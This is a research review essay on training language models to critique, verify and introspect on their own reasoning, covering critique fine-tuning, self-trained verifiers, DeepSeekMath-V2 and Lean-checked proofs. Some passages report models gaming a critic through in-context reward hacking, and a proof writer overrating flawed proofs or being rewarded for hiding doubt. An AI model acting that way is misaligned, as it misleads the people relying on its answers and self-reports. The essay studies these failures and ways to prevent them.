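Wang and colleagues make the comparison that RLTF lacks by training models on either critiques or solutions from the same stronger model. All three models did better with critiques. The critiques' extra length explains little of this advantage, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini it scored 52.0%, still above both kinds of imitation.

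The critiques didn't have to be reliable, either. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of them and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one, GPT-4o approves a wrong solution to 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5 = 0. Multiplying by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The approved solution has −5 in place of −25. Wang and colleagues' own correction restores the −25 but wrongly changes √4191 to 5√213, so checking critiques can introduce errors too.

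Wang and colleagues had the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B criticise its own answers on the MATH and Minerva-Math tests, using two procedures at three sampling temperatures, which control how much a model's answers vary. In ten of the twelve comparisons, self-critique did worse than answering directly at the same temperature. In the other two, it did better by half a point or less.

In one of these procedures, the model answers, judges its answer in a separate step, and starts again from the question if the verdict is "incorrect", for at most eight attempts. The printed prompt for a new attempt does not include the critique, so the critique can affect the result only through its verdict. If the model rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones on each problem, accuracy would rise. On MATH, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the verdicts seem to have carried almost no information.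 In one problem about pairing four bowls with four glasses, the model approved the wrong answer, 1, and on another occasion rejected the right answer, 16.

So training on critiques made this model better at mathematics but did not make it a useful critic of itself. The published results for RL2F do not rule out the same outcome.

Song and colleagues did find better results from self-feedback, and two differences in training could explain it. Their learner trained on critiques of its own current attempts and practised revising with a reward for success, whereas Wang and colleagues' main model trained on critiques of other models' answers and never practised revision. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions. It scored 55.1% when answering directly, slightly below the main model's 57.1%. They report no self-critique test for this version.

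## A verifier trained to imitate itself with the solution in hand

Wang and colleagues' critique-trained model judged its own answers poorly, and Klissarov and colleagues published only one chart on how well their model criticised itself. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a critic specifically on a model's own attempts and tested it in a loop without an answer key.

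Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification (STV), is based on the observation that comparing is easier than solving. A model that misses a flaw in an attempt can often find it by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. STV trains the model to write the critique it would have written with the solution, but without seeing the solution. Wu and Raghunathan call the trained model a verifier, but "critic" is clearer because its output is still a model's opinion.

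### Matching the better-informed critic

In each round, the critic reads a problem x and the latest answer y, then writes a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the answer, the answering model uses this feedback to revise it. The loop ends when the critic accepts an answer or after 20 rounds. The critic judges each answer without being told whether it is correct, and any wrong answer it accepts is scored as wrong.

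Training uses two copies of one model. The teacher's prompt contains the reference solution y* and the student's does not. With V for the student's distribution over critiques and V* for the teacher's, training minimises

E[ D( V(· | x, y), V*(· | x, y, y*) ) ] + λ · (verdict loss)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is zero only when they are identical. The second term is a reinforcement learning objective that rewards the student when its verdict agrees with the answer key. Training therefore uses outside information from both the reference solutions and the answer key, but the finished critic has access to neither.

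STV uses on-policy distillation, so the student writes the critiques during training and the teacher only scores them. Wu and Raghunathan also tried the more obvious procedure, in which the teacher writes critiques and the student learns to reproduce them, but it brought no gain. They attribute this to the student seeing only critiques that have gone well so far. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and if its first sentence blames a correct step, it hasn't been trained on how to continue. On-policy distillation gives it a target for what to write after such a mistake. They offer this explanation only for their own results.

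The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the full method includes the verdict reward and the imitation run apparently did not. A critic trained on the verdict reward alone helped only marginally, so that reward can't explain the difference by itself, but a run with both imitation and the reward would have shown whether the missing reward mattered. The result is relevant to RL2F, whose critique prediction seems closer to the procedure that failed here. However, Song and colleagues' learner also trained on critiques written by its teacher, and it did improve, though it was practising revision for a reward at the same time.

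### Twenty rounds on problems the model usually gets wrong

Qwen3-8B, a small model well behind the strongest of late 2026, was both the answering model and the critic. Wu and Raghunathan sorted competition mathematics problems by how often it solved them in 32 tries. It solved the "hard" problems less than 20% of the time and never solved the "hardest" ones. They removed test problems that closely matched training problems, which left about 150 in each group, and ran 32 separate loops on each problem. They sorted questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark, in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, measured after the final round when there is a critic.

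| Set-up | Hardest mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with untrained critic | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with STV critic | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, one attempt | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The abstract's claim that STV "roughly doubles" accuracy on hard mathematics holds only for the hardest problems, where the loop still ends on a wrong answer about 19 times in 20. On the hard problems, the trained critic improves on the untrained one by a third. In the comparison with larger models, those models answered only once, while the small one could write up to 21 answers and had a critic trained on similar problems. The comparison shows that a trained critic and a lot of extra computation can substitute for a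 larger model.

The critic can be small. After STV training, a 4-billion-parameter critic brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 26.4% on hard mathematics, and a 1.7-billion-parameter critic brought it to 21.7%, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic.

The jump in science is so much larger than in mathematics that it needs a separate explanation. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet et al., 2026) describes the chemistry questions it took from the same benchmark as multiple-choice. If a question has four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that scores 1.5% must be choosing the same wrong options repeatedly. If the critic's rejection only made the model pick one of the other three options at random, the model would then be right one time in three. Much of the rise to 21.0% could therefore come from the critic rejecting the model's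 usual wrong option, regardless of its explanation.

Testing only on difficult problems also makes a critic that rejects freely look better than it is. At a starting accuracy of 10%, Reitich's condition multiplies the rate of spoiled answers by only one ninth, so false alarms do very little harm. Training also encourages free rejection, because a critic that rejected every answer on problems like these would agree with the answer key more than 80% of the time. This can't fully explain the results in mathematics, since the critic trained on verdicts alone had the same incentive and achieved little. But it remains unclear how an STV critic would affect a model that is usually right.

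### Verdicts and explanations

To measure the effect of the explanations separately, Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from the answer key and varied only the text that the answering model received. The baseline was a message saying only that the solution appeared to be incorrect. On hard problems, the untrained critic's explanations added 5.2 points to this baseline, and the STV critic's added another 3.2. This control, which RL2F lacked, shows that the explanations help beyond prompting another attempt, and that the untrained model could already provide most of that help.

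When it used its own verdicts, the STV critic beat the untrained critic by 6.8 points on hard mathematics. Better explanations seem to account for roughly half of that gap and better verdicts for the rest, though the two set-ups differ too much to subtract one result from the other exactly.

Wu and Raghunathan's printed examples suggest that the verdicts improved more than the explanations did. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are 1, 2, ..., 2020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The answering model takes the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answers 1010. In fact each starting term counts in proportion to its position, because the sum of 1 times the first term in the window, 2 times the second and so on never changes as the window moves along. The limit is therefore

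(1² + 2² + ... + 2020²) / (1 + 2 + ... + 2020) = (2 · 2020 + 1) / 3 = 1347

The untrained critic accepts 1010. The STV critic rejects it and correctly flags the plain average as a mistake, but its explanation is only that the recursive averaging leads to "a different limiting behavior", with no mention of the weights.

In another problem, about a slow watch, the untrained critic first rejects the answer, then concludes that it is correct. The STV critic maintains its rejection, but its explanation calls 140 hours an incorrect elapsed time and, in the next sentence, gives 140 hours as the correct one. A model that receives this feedback learns little beyond the need to try again.

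### Rising scores with flat accuracy

Without STV training, the scores the critic gave rose each round while accuracy stayed almost level. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to in-context reward hacking, in which the answering model finds solutions that look increasingly plausible but are still wrong. Dang and colleagues saw the same thing in olympiad proofs.

Part of the pattern would appear even if the answers never became more persuasive. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the critic accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of producing a right answer that the critic accepts, and a 19% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts. After ten attempts, the critic will have accepted an answer in 93% of loops, but only 17% of the accepted answers (4 in 23) will be right. More rounds bring acceptance closer to 100%,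 but the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 17%. If the critic accepted only 4% of wrong answers, that share would be 51%.

It is therefore useful to measure how precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, changes with coverage, the share of loops in which the critic accepts an answer. At equal coverage, the STV critic's precision was three to five times that of the untrained one. Its precision also rose over the rounds. With fixed rates it would stay constant, and one would even expect it to fall, since the easier problems leave the loop first. The rise is good evidence that the revisions themselves were getting better.

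A comparison with plain resampling supports this. Wu and Raghunathan compared r rounds of revision with sampling r + 1 independent answers and having the critic pick one it accepted. Revision did better for the original Qwen3-8B but worse for a version already trained with ordinary RLVR until its accuracy stopped rising. They suggest that this version had been trained only on first answers and never learned to use feedback. The STV critic was better than the untrained one both at guiding revision and at picking among independent answers.

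### Training the answering model inside the loop

The second stage, which Wu and Raghunathan call verifier-in-the-loop training (ViL), trains the answering model while the STV critic stays fixed. Each training episode is a whole loop of answers, critiques and revisions, and the reward depends on whether the last answer matches the key. Training started from the version of Qwen3-8B that had already stopped improving under RLVR.

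The model's first attempts improved even though only the last answer earns the reward, which could have taught it to write careless first answers and rely on the critic. With no critic present, first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR brought no gain. After 20 rounds with the STV critic, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the model with extra RLVR.

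Wu and Raghunathan suggest that learning from diagnostic feedback teaches more general reasoning. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since a critic, like the hints in RL2F, turns some failures into successes that training can reinforce.

However, the loop can use more computation in the same number of steps, because one episode can contain many answers. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, extra attempts per problem were enough for single-turn training to catch up on first answers. Here, extra attempts might have solved more of the failed problems than extra steps did.

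### The run without reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan then asked how much of this depended on the reference solutions. In one run, the answering model went through the same training in the loop but wrote its own critiques, with no STV training. Another run trained the model to continue from the first half of each reference solution. The percentages are averages over the hard and hardest mathematics problems.

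| Training of the answering model | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, own untrained critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Continuing half of a reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, STV critic | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Training with the model's own critiques improved first attempts by 6.1 points, compared with 7.5 points for the STV critic. The 1.4-point difference is small for a test of about 300 problems. After 20 rounds the gap is 3.9 points, but that comparison uses different critics at test time as well as in training.

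This run used no reference solutions, but the answer key still determined the reward for every episode, as it had in the earlier RLVR training. If the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one, the episode earned no reward, and training made such episodes less likely. If a mistaken critique led to a right answer, the episode earned full reward. The critiques were therefore checked only indirectly, through the answers that followed them, but this is still outside verification, even though Wu and Raghunathan's project page describes the run as using no oracle anywhere in the pipeline. The run does show that a model trained with an answer key may gain most of the improvement in its first attempts without ever seeing a worked solution.

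The ablation doesn't show that the model's critiques were responsible for the benefit, because it has no run in which the model trains on repeated attempts after being told only that its answer appears to be wrong. Bezalel and colleagues ran that control on a simpler task, and it produced a considerable part of the benefit.

### What a written critique adds to a reference solution

STV's teacher judges a critique by comparing an attempt with the solution. In a related family of methods, the teacher sees the solution and scores the student's attempt directly, token by token, without a critique. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether these scores shift at the points where the reasoning goes wrong.

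They collected wrong attempts from small and mid-sized reasoning models. One language model marked the faulty sentences, and they kept only those that two others also judged faulty. For each token y_t they then measured how much a piece of extra context b changed its log-probability:

Δ_t = log P(y_t | x, b, y_<t) − log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t is the attempt up to that token. If b helps to correct the error, Δ should be negative just after the faulty sentence, because the model becomes less likely to continue as the student did. Maniparambil and colleagues subtracted the effect of a similar text taken from another problem, and expressed the result relative to the normal variation in correct parts of the same attempt.

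For Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, the reference solution gave +0.11, so it did nothing to discourage the error. A critique by GPT-5.2, given the same solution, gave −0.62. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error requires a search, which a model performs when it writes a critique but not when it only scores a text. STV's teacher also only scores text, but the text is a critique, and predicting the next word of a critique already requires some idea of what is wrong.

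Each critique consisted of quotations from the attempt and a reason for each. With the quotation alone, the effect on the puzzles shrank from −0.62 to −0.16, and with the reason alone it shrank only to −0.47. When the larger Qwen3-8B did the scoring, the quotation alone gave +0.21, meaning that pointing at the faulty sentence without saying what was wrong made the model more inclined to continue the error. The quotation mattered more for where the model reacted, and the reason mattered more for whether it moved toward the error or away from it. This fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the improvement from feedback came from being told the fix.

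A reason can also work by giving away the answer. One problem asks for the residue of sin(1/z), which is the coefficient of 1/z in the series

sin(1/z) = 1/z − 1/(6z³) + ...

and so equals 1. Qwen3-1.7B answers 0, on the grounds that the function has no ordinary pole. Its critique of itself, written with the reference solution in view, quotes the final answer and a line of its own instructions instead of any step in the argument. Its reason then states that the residue is 1. That is correct, but the critic could have copied it from the solution without finding the mistake.

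The same experiments show that STV's starting assumption has limits. Even with the reference solution, Qwen3-1.7B quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in only about 20% of its wrong attempts, compared with about 25% for Qwen3-8B and about 60% for GPT-5.2. Some of the smaller models' failures came from paraphrasing instead of quoting. Still, models of this size often cannot find their own errors even when given the solution, and a student cannot learn from its teacher to find the errors that the teacher misses.

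### Critiques from outside and from the model itself

Maniparambil and colleagues also trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles, using critiques of its wrong attempts to weight the scores around each quoted sentence. They then tested it on puzzles with more people than those in training. Accuracy was 56.7% with a teacher that saw only the reference solution, 60.6% when GPT-5-mini's critiques were added, and 59.3% when the model wrote the critiques itself. Self-written critiques recovered two thirds of the gain from GPT-5-mini's. With 300 test puzzles, the 1.3-point difference between the two critics could easily be chance, and the full 3.9-point gain is only slightly more reliable. On puzzles of the size used in training, accuracy was slightly lower with self-written critiques (73.5%) than with no critiques (74.5%).

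Zuin and colleagues made a similar comparison in September 2026, as a side experiment in a larger study of self-distillation. A teacher read feedback on the student's answer and then scored that answer. Either GPT-5 mini or the student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the feedback. They tested both kinds of feedback on chemistry questions, using two measures of the distance between teacher and student. Forward KL raises the probability of everything the teacher favours, while reverse KL concentrates on what the student already tends to write. Switching from reverse to forward KL lowered accuracy with GPT-5 mini's feedback. With self-written feedback, the switch raised accuracy to the level of the best ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, without reducing the model's general abilities.

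Another task used base-nine arithmetic throughout, with no mention of this in the problems. GPT-5 mini's greater knowledge was a handicap here. It had trouble accepting the reference solutions, and its reasoning became so long that Zuin and colleagues dropped the comparison. The student could still learn from its own feedback on this task.

In both studies, the student wrote the "self-written" critiques with the reference solution in its prompt. The results suggest that a critic need not be a stronger model if it has the solution, which was also the assumption behind RL2F's teacher. The results are not evidence about critiques written without the solution.

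### From checking one's own work to checking others'

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, studied verdicts without explanations. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters only to judge whether their own answers to mathematics problems were right, using an answer key to supply the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models to answer the problems, then had each version judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

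| Judge | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to check its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training each model to check its own work also made it better at judging another model's. This is the reverse of learning self-critique from others' feedback, but it suggests that checking one's own work and checking another's are partly the same skill. The test of that claim is fairly easy, though, because the other model is also built on a Qwen model and may make similar mistakes. Training to check beat training to answer by about 16 points for the smallest judge and 10.5 for the middle one, but by less than one point for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

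The models trained to check also became about as good at answering as those trained to answer. On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to check averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to answer, and used about a quarter as many tokens. At the smallest size, both kinds of training brought only modest gains over a majority vote among the untrained model's answers. That vote was right on 52.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with 54.2% after training to answer and 55.2% after training to check.

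When that smallest model also used its verdicts to weight the vote, its score on MATH500 rose further, to 56.4%. The same procedure with the untrained model's verdicts lowered its score on another test, Minerva, from 14.3% to 10.7%. The trained model's verdicts left its Minerva score unchanged at 16.2%.

Verdict training therefore helped Chen and colleagues' model more than the verdict reward alone helped the model in Wu and Raghunathan's refinement loop, but the training data also differed. Chen and colleagues dropped problems on which every attempt was wrong and gave the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that rejecting everything would earn only half the possible reward.

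## A proof writer rewarded for grading itself truthfully

Chen and colleagues could train a model to judge its own answers because they had an answer key to check each judgement against. Mathematical proofs can't be checked this way, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have no steps in common, and a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from experts' judgements of proofs and, in stages, taught a model to judge its own proofs in the same way. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

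### From expert marks to a grader

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts marked a sample of the proofs on a scale with three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or a serious gap. Another model then learned to write a critique that lists any flaws and ends with a score. If s is the expert's mark and s′ the model's score, its reward was

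1 − |s′ − s|

provided the critique followed the required format. This grader, which Shao and colleagues call a verifier, never sees a reference solution.

This reward depends only on whether the grader's score matches the expert's. Suppose a proof divides by zero in its fifth step, and the grader gives it 0 because of a nonexistent mistake in the second. If the expert also gave it 0, the grader earns the full reward, even though its critique would lead a writer to fix the wrong step.

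To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that rates critiques. Experts rated some of the grader's critiques on whether the flaws existed and whether they justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce these ratings. The team then continued training the grader, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by an imaginary flaw received little or no reward.

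On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier that produced these ratings was also used to reward the grader in training, and Shao and colleagues report no new ratings by experts. Wu and Raghunathan got only weak results with a substitute meta-verifier, so this step may be hard to reproduce.

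### What the writer earns by admitting a flaw

The proof writer could already improve a proof when the grader pointed out its flaws. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the grader easily found errors. They don't report how often this happened. The cause may have been habit more than an inability to find errors, since in their procedure the writer starts out as a copy of the grader.

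They therefore rewarded the writer for its assessment as well as its proof. Now let s be the grader's score for the proof, s′ the score the writer gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-critique. If the response has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

The table shows the highest reward available in each case, which requires a self-critique that the meta-verifier rates at 1.

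| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Overrating its own proof doesn't raise the writer's reward, because the writer's score affects the reward only through its distance from the grader's score, s. A writer that presents a worthless proof as perfect gets nothing, whereas one that admits the failure and correctly explains it gets 0.24. If the writer also set s, it could give every proof a 1.

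The weights also keep the writer from deliberately producing bad proofs that are easy to grade. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 even if the writer grades it badly, more than three times the maximum for a worthless proof that the writer grades accurately. The best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before answering. The prompt supports this by including the marking scheme and stating that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

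The formula can reward the writer for hiding its doubt when it can't locate an error. Suppose the writer estimates a 40% chance that its proof is perfect and a 60% chance that it is worthless, but it can't find the flaw, so any flaw it names would earn an average rating of only 0.5. Claiming a perfect proof then earns an expected 0.4 of the honesty term (the part with weight 0.24), while calling the proof worthless earns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the reward encourages the writer to report errors it can locate, but not always to reveal how confident it is.

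"Honest" here also means "in agreement with the grader". If a proof contains an error that neither the grader nor the meta-verifier can detect, the writer earns the full reward both for the proof and for saying it is correct. This is a danger when the grader and writer come from the same model.

### Replacing the experts

Shao and colleagues alternated between training the grader and training the writer. As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to mark its proofs, so the model gradually took over the marking.

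For each new proof, the grader writes n separate critiques. If a critique reports a flaw, the meta-verification step runs m times (here m is a count, not the rating above), and the critique counts as valid if most of those runs confirm it. If at least k of the critiques that give the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If none of the reported flaws is confirmed, the proof receives a 1. Otherwise, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to an expert.

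The procedure relies on many critiques finding a flaw that one would miss, and on a reported flaw being easier to confirm than to find. If each critique has an independent chance q of catching a real flaw, n critiques all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 10%, ten critiques would miss the flaw 35% of the time and 64 critiques about 0.1% of the time. But if q is zero, adding critiques doesn't help, and the grader is trained on a label that calls the wrong proof perfect.

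In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't report figures for that agreement or the values of n, m and k.

### Competition results and who marked them

Some of the published results rest on the grader's opinion and others on people's.

| Test | Attempts per problem | Marked by | Result |
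|---|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | 8 separate proofs | Grader, majority of 8 critiques | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 32 runs of up to 8 attempts | Grader, majority of 32 critiques | Scores rise with more attempts |
| IMO 2025 | Large search | Experts | 5 of 6 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Large search | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
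| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | Large search | Experts | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 |

The in-house comparison favours DeepSeek's model, because its writer had trained to satisfy this line of graders and its rivals had not.

The shortlist test is the closest to ordinary self-refinement. The writer revises its proof, without an answer key, until it gives itself a perfect score or has made eight attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased, and the proofs the writer rated highest scored well above the average run. Its self-assessments therefore helped predict the grader's scores. It is less certain that they also tracked correctness, and Shao and colleagues ran no control in which the writer revised without critiquing itself.

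The contest results are stronger evidence, but they required a lot of computation. A single model writes all the proofs and critiques, without a reference solution. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 critiques of each. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring those that report flaws. The model writes one revision from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ends after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. All 16 rounds would produce about 8,000 proofs and, if each receives 64 critiques, half a million critiques for a single problem.

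A search this large will also find proofs whose errors the critic rarely notices. An error that only one critique in a hundred catches has a 53% chance of passing all 64. The experts' marks are therefore an important check, and they were reassuring. The solved problems had all passed 64 checks out of 64, and when the model failed to fully solve a problem, it had typically identified the real flaws itself, though the three contests included only four such problems. Shao and colleagues also don't describe checking whether problems from the 2024 contests were among the 17,503 used in training.

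Their experts also marked the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half, the model beat the Google DeepMind system that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, and it was, in their description, competitive on the harder half. The marks for the other systems came from the benchmark's creators, so differences in strictness may have affected the comparison.

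These results are good evidence that rewarding honesty can train a model to assess its own proofs, as long as the standard of honesty comes from outside the writer. They are weaker evidence of how much the honesty reward improved the proofs themselves, because Shao and colleagues don't report a comparison run in which a writer was trained with the same grader but rewarded only for its proofs.

### Proofs that a program checks

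A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof by calculation instead of relying on a grader's opinion. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so the persuasiveness of the argument does not affect the result. Lean is an external verifier in the sense used here, but DeepSeek's grader is not, even if it is run many times.

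The drawback is that every step has to be written in the formal language, though this is less of an obstacle than it was. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a complete Lean proof (Quartz, 2026).

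Lean checks only what is in the code. If the formal theorem assumes a condition that nothing can satisfy, a valid proof of it is worthless, and a person has to notice. The code may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has confirmed the one in the code, and the written one still needs checking.

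### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They show what happens when a model produces proofs faster than anyone can check them, though they don't test DeepSeek's method. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems given to the model. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

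Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. The Lean proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae cites a Scientific American report that experts had detected the error in the withdrawn papers.

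The error rate is unknown, because three of the 722 have been withdrawn but nobody has checked the rest to the same standard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

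Asking another model doesn't settle whether a proof is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says she gave one of the best-known results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which called it "a serious hallucination". We can't tell from that verdict alone whether the model found a real error or rejected a correct proof that it couldn't follow.

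Human checking is slow. One of the manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry. The proof was still unverified at the end of November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had already simplified his research, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

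## Whether better self-critique is introspection

When a model finds a flaw in its own answer, it may just be reading the answer as an outsider would. To test for introspection in the strict sense, researchers give a second model the same evidence about the first. If the first model has privileged access to its own states, it should predict or explain itself better than the second model does.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

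Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these experiments in *Looking Inward*, where they asked models about the answers they would give to a prompt. For example, a model sees the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and has to name the second letter of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both models on new sets of prompts and didn't let them reason in writing.

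Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

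Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training in self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write and then reporting the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

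One of their negative results is closer to self-critique. They trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior at least as well as Llama did.

### An advantage for similar models

A model may also predict itself better than another model does just because the two are unlike each other. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this objection in a study of linguistic knowledge, a subject in which linguists have long used introspection, inferring rules of grammar from people's judgements of which sentences sound acceptable. Models trained on different data differ in many ways, so a fair test needs an outsider that closely resembles the target. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*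 reports that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves once similarity was taken into account. It interprets this as evidence that models model themselves well because they share their own learned abstractions, without any explicit awareness of their processing.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this point in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B represents. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a certain kind of text, such as names of cities. The descriptions received two kinds of score, both out of 100. For new features, a language-model judge scored how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions. For whole activations, the score measured how well a description predicted where the activation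 pattern occurs.

| Model writing the descriptions | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned in advance | 63.9 | 12.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's privileged access helps it explain itself. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target model, explained the target as well as the target itself did, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved greatly once its activations were aligned with the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity to the target. The experimenters also inserted the activation into every explainer's input, so the target had no private information and was just better at interpreting what they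 all received.

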